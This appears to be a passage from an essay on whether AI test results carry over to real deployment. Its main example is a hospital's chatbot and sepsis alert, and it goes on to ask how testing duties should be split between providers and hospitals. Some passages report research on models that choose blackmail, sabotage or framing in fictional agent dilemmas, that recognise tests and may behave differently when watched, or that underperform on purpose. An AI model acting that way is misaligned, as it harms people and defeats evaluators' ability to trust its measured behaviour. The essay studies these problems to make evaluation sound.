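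The simulators were easier to serve than people. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o, one of the simulators. Simulators also tended to give every detail at the start and complained less when something went wrong. Most general-purpose simulators led to higher success rates than people did, but a deployer cannot correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users made the agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. They were the poorest substitute for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

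### Why writing down a distribution is not enough

A company could define its own target distribution, for example 40% questions about medication, 30% about symptoms and 30% about appointments, and then calculate an average score and a confidence interval. Mukundan and colleagues argue that this calculation does not show that future conversations will follow the distribution. What users write depends on their own choices, the model's replies, the interface and the workflow, and past conversations alone do not determine how these will combine. The company therefore needs evidence that its test conversations resemble the intended use. Without it, the average only describes performance on the benchmark, and the company cannot offer it to the hospital as a guarantee.

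A hospital that buys a sepsis alert can start its forecast from the records of its past sepsis patients, although, as with any forecast, next year's patients may differ from last year's. Before it launches a chatbot, it has no past conversations with the chatbot to start from. Records of telephone calls to its nurses might help, though people may tell a chatbot different things.

The argument is weaker for established products. A company with millions of users can check whether last month's conversations predicted this month's. This check would supply the evidence Mukundan and colleagues ask for, but only for that product and its users.

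### When the test itself changes the result

The format of a test can change the measured performance even when the patients stay the same. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that OpenAI's health chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. The chatbot had to choose one of four letters and could not ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) reran the four cases behind that figure on six other models.

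| Format | Emergencies rated as less urgent |
|---|---|
| Original wording, answer by letter | 17% |
| Patient's wording, answer by letter | 21% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 50% |

Every failure in the last row was a recommendation to seek care the same day, which the scoring counted as care within 24 to 48 hours. Much of the difference may be measurement shift, although the study could not fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored. In a separate experiment on an asthma case, the effect was reversed. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. A hospital therefore cannot assume that exam-style tests consistently overstate or consistently understate a model's performance.

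Training can also weaken the link between a test and other situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models made by their employer, Anthropic, on fictional dilemmas in which a model acting as an agent could achieve its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas, all showing good behaviour, reduced the rate to 15%. When the training examples also contained better ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

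Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered other situations, so a buyer who saw only the test results might wrongly think the problem was almost solved. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faces a dilemma and asks the model for advice, worked as well on the test and better on the audits. The test cases had been a useful sample of a wider class of situations, but they became a poor one once the training data contained close copies of them. A deployer should therefore ask whether a provider trained its model on cases resembling those in its reported tests. The audits are also tests, so they do not show how the model behaves in use.

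### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because the conversation looks like a test. The selection diagram would be

S → signs of a test → model's behaviour

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, with 413 of the first and 333 of the second. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three families of closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model did best.

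The study measured whether models can recognise tests when asked. It did not examine whether they notice tests unprompted or act on what they notice. Li and colleagues do cite experiments in which altering a model's internal signals of test recognition changed its safety-related behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) also describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6, during a test of web research, hypothesised that it was taking that particular test.

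Suppose a model gives harmful advice in 1% of conversations it takes for tests and 5% of all others. If it recognises 80% of tests, the rate measured in testing is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%. If it mistakes 10% of real conversations for tests, the rate in use is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 5% = 4.6%. The basic transport formula would correct the estimate, but applying it requires knowing which conversations the model took for tests, and a model's own statements are incomplete evidence of that.

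A model might also behave worse in a test than in deployment, either because its actions in the test have no real consequences or because it is deliberately underperforming.

Test recognition does not distort the estimate if it happens equally often in use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes recognition caused by the task from recognition caused by the test environment. If an odd request makes a model suspect a test, the result can still carry over as long as real users make the same request equally often. A fake computer system that no deployer would have is a bigger problem, because it can cause suspicion that would not arise in use.

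### Narrowing the permitted use

One remedy is to restrict the model enough that someone can say what its target population is. Makers of automated vehicles do this with an operational design domain, a list of the places, roads, weather and traffic in which a vehicle may drive itself. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) treat the domain as part of the safety claim. They cite a comparison between human drivers and 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars. Even a favourable comparison supports conclusions only about matching conditions, so a company that expands into a snowy city needs new evidence.

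The hospital could similarly limit its model to summarising emergency visits, in English, from one record system. Last year's visits would then provide realistic test inputs, and doctors could check the summaries to measure how often the model makes errors. The restriction would not in itself make those errors rare. Mukundan and colleagues cite a study of this kind, which found invented information in 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits and clinically relevant omissions in 47%. Those rates are out of date because GPT-4 is an old model, but a hospital could repeat the study with a current one.

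Limits on use are harder to enforce for a chatbot than for an automated car. The car's software can keep it inside a mapped area, but patients can type anything into a chatbot. A filter could reject questions outside the permitted topics, but it would make mistakes, and the hospital would have to test it too. Restricting topics would also remove some of the flexibility that made a general-purpose model attractive.

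The permitted use should also specify the model's version. One of the models Hua and colleagues tested was available under the name "chat-latest", which does not identify a fixed version. A hospital that tests a model under such a name in March may be using a different version in April, and its test results would no longer clearly apply. The hospital can avoid this only if the provider offers a fixed version and keeps it available.

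### Testing on real conversations

Providers with many users can test a new model on past conversations. They remove an old model's reply, let the new model write its own, and count how often it misbehaves. OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation and applied it to about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying information. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they looked at data from its actual use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), the paper on the method, reports that the method generally outperformed traditional tests. Real conversations also contain fewer signs of a test.

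The method only partly handles inputs that depend on earlier replies. Suppose the old model asked a vomiting patient about diabetes, and the patient said they had missed their insulin. A new model that takes over at that point can give excellent advice even if it would never have asked about diabetes. Replaying only the last reply therefore tests how the new model uses information the old one obtained. Agents are even harder to test, because the test must also recreate the state of the software they use, such as which appointments were free that day.

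*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* also has limited coverage. It used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded ChatGPT Enterprise (the version for organisations) and traffic through the API, which other companies' software uses to reach the model. The sample therefore leaves out deployers such as a hospital that builds its chatbot on the API.

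Outsiders have even less access. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) investigates whether public collections of conversations can substitute for private ones. Even if the public collections predict a provider's overall traffic well, they may include few conversations from people like the hospital's patients.

The hospital can replay its own conversations once it has some, subject to privacy law, but it should be careful if it switches to another company's model. Li and colleagues found that models judged transcripts written by Claude models to be more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. The difference persisted even after the researchers replaced up to nine of the last messages, so the old model's style may affect how realistic a replayed conversation looks to the new one.

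### What each party can observe

The table shows who could produce each kind of evidence for the hospital's chatbot, leaving aside who should.

| Evidence | Model's provider | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of instructions, languages and answer formats | Can test a wide range | Can test its own combination |
| Whether training used cases like the tests | Knows | Depends on disclosure |
| Recognition of tests | Can question the model and examine its internal signals | Can usually only question the model |
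| Replies to real conversations | Can replay those it may keep and use | Can replay its own |
| Effect on patients' health | Rarely learns of it | Can follow patients up |

Only the hospital can test its exact instructions and tools with its own patients, unless it gives the provider access. Only the provider can examine the training data and, for most leading models, the internal signals. If a third company builds the chatbot, it also holds some of the evidence. Article 25(4) of the EU's AI Act requires a written agreement between that company and its model supplier, but that agreement does not include the hospital.

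Complaints are a poor substitute for this evidence. Lin and colleagues warn that people cannot rank systems by incident counts collected for monitoring without also knowing how much each system was used. For example, thirty complaints from 100,000 conversations is a lower rate than ten from 10,000. The organisation running a system usually has the best record of its use, but may also have an interest in the result.

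Neither the provider nor the deployer can see some of the interaction. A patient might read the first lines of a reply about food poisoning, close the chat and stay at home with a dangerous complication of diabetes. The provider may have no access to the conversation, and the hospital would have a short transcript that looks the same as one from a patient who got a helpful answer. To tell the two cases apart, the hospital would have to contact a sample of users and ask what happened next.

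## Which duties should fall on whom?

Only the hospital can contact the people who used its chatbot or count its own sepsis cases, but whether it should do either depends on a legal or moral premise. One possible premise is that if patients could die for lack of some information, the only party able to get it should do so. Another is that a company must show that its product works for each customer, in which case the company should pay for the count.

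### Four premises about responsibility

A party might owe a duty because it controls the cause of a problem, knows about the problem, can prevent the harm most cheaply, or profits from the product. Lawyers and economists call the party that can prevent harm most cheaply the "cheapest cost avoider", a term from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. The table shows how control, knowledge and cost apply to four problems with the alert.

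| Problem at the hospital | Who controls the cause | Who knows about it | Who can prevent harm most cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometers read half a degree low | Hospital | Hospital, if it checks them | Hospital |
| The model misses more cases among patients over 85 | Company | Company, if it tested them | Company, by warning every buyer |
| Sepsis is rarer than in the company's tests | Nobody | Each party knows half | Company, by publishing predictive values for several sepsis rates |
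| A local infection causes sepsis with little fever | Nobody | Nobody at first | Hospital can notice it; company can correct the model |

Profit would give the same answer in every row, because both parties hope to gain from the alert whatever goes wrong with it.

The premises lead to the same answer about the thermometers, but to different answers when sepsis is simply rarer at the hospital than in the company's tests. Nobody caused that difference, so a rule based only on control would leave the nurses to discover the false alerts. A rule based on cost would give the company the small task of stating what share of alerts are correct at different rates of sepsis. With 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, 14% of alerts are correct where 2% of patients have sepsis, 30% where 5% do, and 47% where 10% do.

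A duty to disclose only what a company knows has a different weakness, in that it would reward the company for not testing. A company that never tests its model on patients over 85 won't know that the model misses more cases among them, so it would have nothing to disclose. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, avoids this by asking what a party could reasonably foresee. Even without testing, a company can foresee that a model may do badly on patients who barely appear in its training data.

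Teichmann's other principles are control, benefit and capability, which means having the skills and resources to do a task. Teichmann argues that together the four principles give no one a task they cannot do and let no one escape responsibility by blaming others. That works for the thermometers but not for the local infection, which nobody controls or foresees and which a small hospital may lack the staff to detect. Teichmann's example of capability is a hospital validating a diagnostic tool on its own patients, which the maker cannot do at every site, but some hospitals can't do it either.

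Control and knowledge can also belong to different parties. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, cite an argument by Fraser and Suzor that a party can be coherently accountable only if it has both. With the sepsis alert, the company knows how the model uses temperature, while the hospital controls the thermometers. The company can give the hospital both by telling it what it knows, which is usually cheaper than inspecting every buyer's equipment. So even someone who holds the hospital responsible for everything on its wards has a reason to require disclosure from the company. For regulated firms in general, Reed and colleagues would similarly keep the firm that uses the AI primarily responsible, but also hold its suppliers to account for the risks they help to create.

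Profit is a better guide to who should pay for a task than to who should do it. Earning money from a sepsis alert does not give the company access to the hospital's records, so the hospital could count its sepsis cases and bill the company for the work. Assigning tasks by profit would also exempt the provider of a free model, even though a free model can miss as many cases as an expensive one.

### A division based on the kinds of shift

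If whoever can most easily prevent serious harm should do so, and nobody escapes a duty by choosing not to look, then the earlier analysis of what carries over under each kind of shift supports the following division of duties.

| Duty | Who owes it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Results by subgroup, with the number of patients in each | Provider | It can prepare them once for every buyer |
| Definitions of inputs and outcomes | Provider | Buyers cannot reconstruct them |
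| How it found its test sites | Provider | It chose or recruited them |
| Known failures | Provider | It hears from many sites |
| Description of its patients, including how common the outcome is | Deployer | It has their records |
| Check of devices, units and missing data | Deployer | It controls them |
| Monitoring during use | Deployer | It learns what happened to its patients |
| Local outcomes before staff rely on the model, where concept shift is plausible | Deployer collects them; provider gives access and shares the cost | Neither can run the test alone |

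Someone who assigns duties according to who profits would accept most of these tasks but might make the provider pay for more of them. The provider's duty to disclose how it found its test sites is meant to address site selection bias.

The duty to report subgroup results needs a limit, because testing a small group can require a very large sample. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) shows why an overall result can't replace subgroup results. Suppose the standard is an error rate below 10%, and the model is wrong for half the patients in one group and 5% of everyone else. The model would still meet the standard if the group made up less than 11% of patients. But if a provider samples patients as they arrive, it needs to sample 100 patients, on average, to find one from a group that makes up 1% of them.

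A provider can avoid much of the cost of testing on patients over 85 by picking extra ones from its records. It can't do this for a group its records don't identify. A reasonable duty would therefore require the provider to test the groups for which it has grounds to expect a difference, and to list the groups it did not test.

Local outcomes are needed only where concept shift is plausible, so someone has to judge when it is. One sign is a local difference in infections or treatment. Another is a model whose inputs reflect how staff work, such as how often they order a test. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, argue that such models will not work equally well everywhere, and perhaps should not. They would be suspicious of a model for predicting readmissions that performed the same in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. The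 provider knows which inputs its model uses and the hospital knows how its staff work, so neither can rule out concept shift until they share what they know.

### When a provider narrows the stated use

A provider could reduce its duties by stating a narrower use. If the company recommends its alert only for teaching hospitals with a night-time laboratory, it has fewer groups to test. If the company is sincere, this is useful because a small hospital then learns that no evidence covers its patients. But a company could abuse this by stating a narrow use and still selling to everyone.

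deVadoss analyses a similar problem in which a deployer declares its mix of uses, an auditor tests the system on that mix, and a regulator later imposes a penalty based on the squared differences from actual use. Applied to the company, suppose it declares that 90% of its patients will be in teaching hospitals, but only 60% are. The penalty is proportional to 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. If it exaggerates by one percentage point instead of 30, the penalty is 900 times smaller, while the advantage of an easier test may be only about 30 times smaller. Some small exaggeration therefore pays, however large the fine. A heavier fine limits how much bad performance a company can hide but does not make it fully honest. deVadoss tested the scheme only on simulated data, and it requires a regulator that can see actual use.

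A simpler check is to look at the company's customer list. If the company knowingly supplies a hospital outside the stated use, it could have a duty either to test the product for that hospital or to warn it in writing that there is no evidence of how the product performs on the hospital's patients. A warning alone would give the hospital little protection if it has no alternative product and no staff to run a test.

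### What local outcomes cost

The cost depends on how precise the answer must be. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, give this formula for the number of patients needed to estimate sensitivity:

N = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ (SE² × prevalence)

SE is the standard error, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. If the hospital wants to estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within 8 percentage points, SE must be 0.08 ÷ 1.96, or about 0.0408. The hospital then needs 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.0408², or about 96 patients with sepsis. If 2% of its patients have sepsis, it must follow about 4,800 patients to find that many.

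That standard is modest. Whittle and colleagues generally suggest an interval no more than 10 points wide (plus or minus 5 points), which requires about 12,300 patients. The 96 figure is also close to an older rule of thumb of at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) accept that rule as a starting point but prefer a calculation for the particular model and setting.

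Smaller tests can mislead badly. Riley and colleagues simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated model that predicted whether COVID-19 patients would deteriorate, with 100 patients in each test. Among patients with a predicted risk of 5% or less, the estimated actual risk ranged from about 0% to 30% across the tests. A hospital that ran one of the misleading tests might reject a good model.

Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is easier to measure. If it is 14%, the hospital can estimate it to within 8 points from about 72 flagged patients, whom it would find among roughly 640 admissions. This estimate would address the nurses' complaint about false alerts but would not show how many septic patients the alert misses.

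A local test takes as much work at a small hospital as at a large one. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per record, 4,800 records take 800 hours. That costs a hospital with 1,000 admissions a year 50 times as much per admission as one with 50,000. If the company paid for every local test and raised its price per admission, large hospitals would in effect subsidise small ones. The calculation doesn't settle whether that would be fair.

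### What a small hospital can do

Small and independent hospitals already test less. In a 2024 survey that Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, 41% of independent hospitals that used predictive models had checked the accuracy of all or most of them on local data, compared with 76% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) reports possible reasons, including cost, a lack of technical staff or financial incentive, and a belief that nobody requires testing. A legal duty to test would change only the last of these unless it came with money or help.

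A hospital with 1,000 admissions a year would wait almost five years to see 96 new cases of sepsis, but its records from the past five years should already contain about 100. Youssef and colleagues suggest testing the model on such historical data first, then running it silently on current patients. A small hospital can rely mainly on the historical test and keep the silent run just long enough to find faults in the live data feed and large errors in the predictive value. The historical results would be less reliable if the hospital had replaced its monitors or record software during those five years, or had recorded sepsis poorly.

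To run the historical test before buying, the hospital would need a contract that gives it access to the model. Teichmann recommends that the EU's AI Office publish standard clauses for contracts between providers of general-purpose models and the firms that build on them. Under these clauses, the provider would supply specified information, warn customers about newly discovered risks and help to fix them. A hospital's version could add a right to run the model on old records and to cancel without charge if it fails. Standard clauses would spare a small hospital the cost of drafting its own, but a company could still refuse to sign them. Refusing would be harder if a large group of hospitals insisted on the clauses or if the law required them.

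Teichmann also proposes an online portal where providers post their documentation and risk analyses. The portal would help small buyers compare products, but it would contain nothing about their own patients.

If a hospital can't test the alert at all, it can still limit what staff do with it. For example, a nurse could re-examine the patient after an alert, before anyone gives fluids or antibiotics. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* similarly recommends matching the amount of validation to the consequences of using the model. A hospital's lack of resources is a reason to help it or to expect less testing from it, but an untested alert is no safer there, so the hospital should rely on the alert less.

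Switching the alert off can also harm patients, because an alert that catches 55% of cases instead of the promised 80% may still catch some that busy nurses would miss. deVadoss proves that any measure that counts only a system's failures will rate withdrawing the system as better if the fallback fails less often, even if the fallback's drawbacks outweigh the failures it prevents. A hospital should therefore compare the alert's performance with care on its own wards without the alert, as well as with the company's promise.

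### Pooling cases across hospitals

Small hospitals can also test the alert together. Five hospitals that each admit 1,000 patients a year, with a sepsis rate of 2%, would see about 100 cases in a year, enough to estimate the alert's average sensitivity across them to within 8 percentage points. They would need to use the same definition of sepsis.

The average can hide a bad result at one hospital. If the alert catches 85% of cases at four hospitals and 60% at the fifth, the average is 80%. Each hospital has only about 20 cases, so its separate estimate is uncertain by about 18 points either way.

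A statistical model can combine one hospital's results with the group's, as Meager's did with trials of small loans. Suppose the alert catches 12 of one hospital's 20 cases, or 60%, while the group's average is 80%. If true sensitivity typically varies between hospitals by 5 points, the best estimate for this hospital is about 75%. If it varies by 10 points, the estimate is about 69%. Five hospitals are too few to determine how much sensitivity varies, so the group would have to take that figure from larger studies.

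Pooling cases works best among hospitals that share whatever might change the relation between inputs and outcomes. Five hospitals in a region that face the same resistant infection can learn from each other's cases even if all five differ from the company's test sites. Adding a distant teaching hospital would make the average more precise but less relevant to those five.

The company is well placed to organise the test because it already supplies all five hospitals, but it also has an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues don't think such an interest invalidates an operator's own analyses, but they ask for open definitions and methods, and for independent replication where feasible. For the sepsis alert, the hospitals could agree on the definition and threshold before the test and have someone outside the company count the cases.

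### How often to repeat a test

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that patients and measurements vary between places and change over time, so one favourable test can't establish that a model works. Youssef and colleagues conclude that recurring local validation should replace external validation. Each hospital would test a model before using it and at intervals afterwards, adjusting it where necessary.

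The case for repeated local testing is strong, but it should not replace external validation. Tests at several outside hospitals show how much performance varies, which helps a buyer decide whether a product is worth testing. They also supply the figures for variation between hospitals that a small group needs for pooling. In Europe, a hospital that adjusts the model may also take on a provider's legal duties.

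Repeated checks also reveal less at a small hospital, which might see only 20 cases of sepsis a year. Suppose it investigates whenever the alert catches 11 or fewer of the 20. If sensitivity is still 80%, it has a 1% chance of investigating needlessly. If sensitivity has fallen to 55%, it has about a 59% chance of noticing within the year. An annual check can therefore reveal a very large drop in sensitivity but will usually miss a moderate one.

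The hospital can supplement the annual check by monitoring the model's inputs daily. This monitoring can miss a change or raise a false alarm. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which concerns AI systems that modify themselves, recommends treating an alarm as a reason to reassess the system, but not treating the absence of alarms as proof that earlier guarantees still hold. If the temperatures recorded for a sepsis alert suddenly drop, someone should check the thermometers and, if those are accurate, follow up some patients. A planned change, such as a new version of the model or a new intensive-care unit, is also a good time to test again.

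### Deciding what the evidence allows

Dividing up the testing leaves open what happens if the results are poor. Mukundan and colleagues propose a document called a Validity Case, which states the claims a decision relies on and the evidence for each. They divide the work much as above, with providers supplying evidence of the system's capabilities and known limitations, and deployers justifying its local use and explaining how they act on its output. A separate assessor then judges whether the evidence supports that use. The table gives the four possible findings, with examples for the sepsis alert.

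| Finding | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reformulate or withdraw it | "Detects sepsis early", with no definition of "early" |
| The claim is clear but the evidence is insufficient | Gather evidence, narrow the use or do not rely on it | Nobody has tested the alert where the laboratory closes at night |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Permit only that use, and monitor it | Staff use the alert only while the laboratory is open |
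| The evidence contradicts the claim | Suspend use, investigate and reconsider past decisions | Two of the first 50 alerts are correct |

The proposal's main advantage is that it links each finding to a consequence, which a disclosure rule alone does not. Under a disclosure rule, a company that publishes a poor result for elderly patients has done its duty even if every buyer ignores the result. Under a Validity Case, the hospital would have to explain why it still uses the alert for those patients.

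Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal needs testing in practice and that a completed form provides no assurance by itself. They add that evidence shared by a provider can reduce duplicated work but cannot replace local justification. A small hospital could meet that requirement with pooled results if it gave reasons to think its patients and practices resemble those of the other hospitals. It would still need a competent, independent assessor, and it may be no more able to afford one than to afford the test itself, although several hospitals could share an assessor.

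### When several parties share a duty

Splitting the work creates a risk that each party will assume another has done it. The company may believe that the hospital tests the alert locally, while the hospital takes the company's certificate as proof that the alert works. The same can happen inside a hospital. In the survey that Chang and colleagues analyse, 74% of hospitals that used predictive models named more than one group or person as accountable for evaluating them, and a quarter named four. Respondents could tick every option that applied, so their answers don't show whether these hospitals divide the work carefully or nobody is in charge.

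*Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of research on AI governance, recommends a responsibility matrix, which is a list of who owns each task, agreed before deployment. Each entry specifies the evidence the owner must produce and whom to alert if a result crosses a threshold. If each entry names one owner, the matrix is more useful than a general statement that the company and the hospital are jointly responsible.

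For the small hospital, one entry might make the quality manager responsible for reviewing the first 50 alerts by 1 March and switching the alert off if two or fewer were correct. If 14% of alerts are correct, as expected at a 2% sepsis rate, the chance of a result that poor is about 2%. A second entry might give the company two weeks to explain the result and supply any test data the hospital needs. A third should specify who pays for the review, because a manager with a deadline but no staff time will probably miss it.
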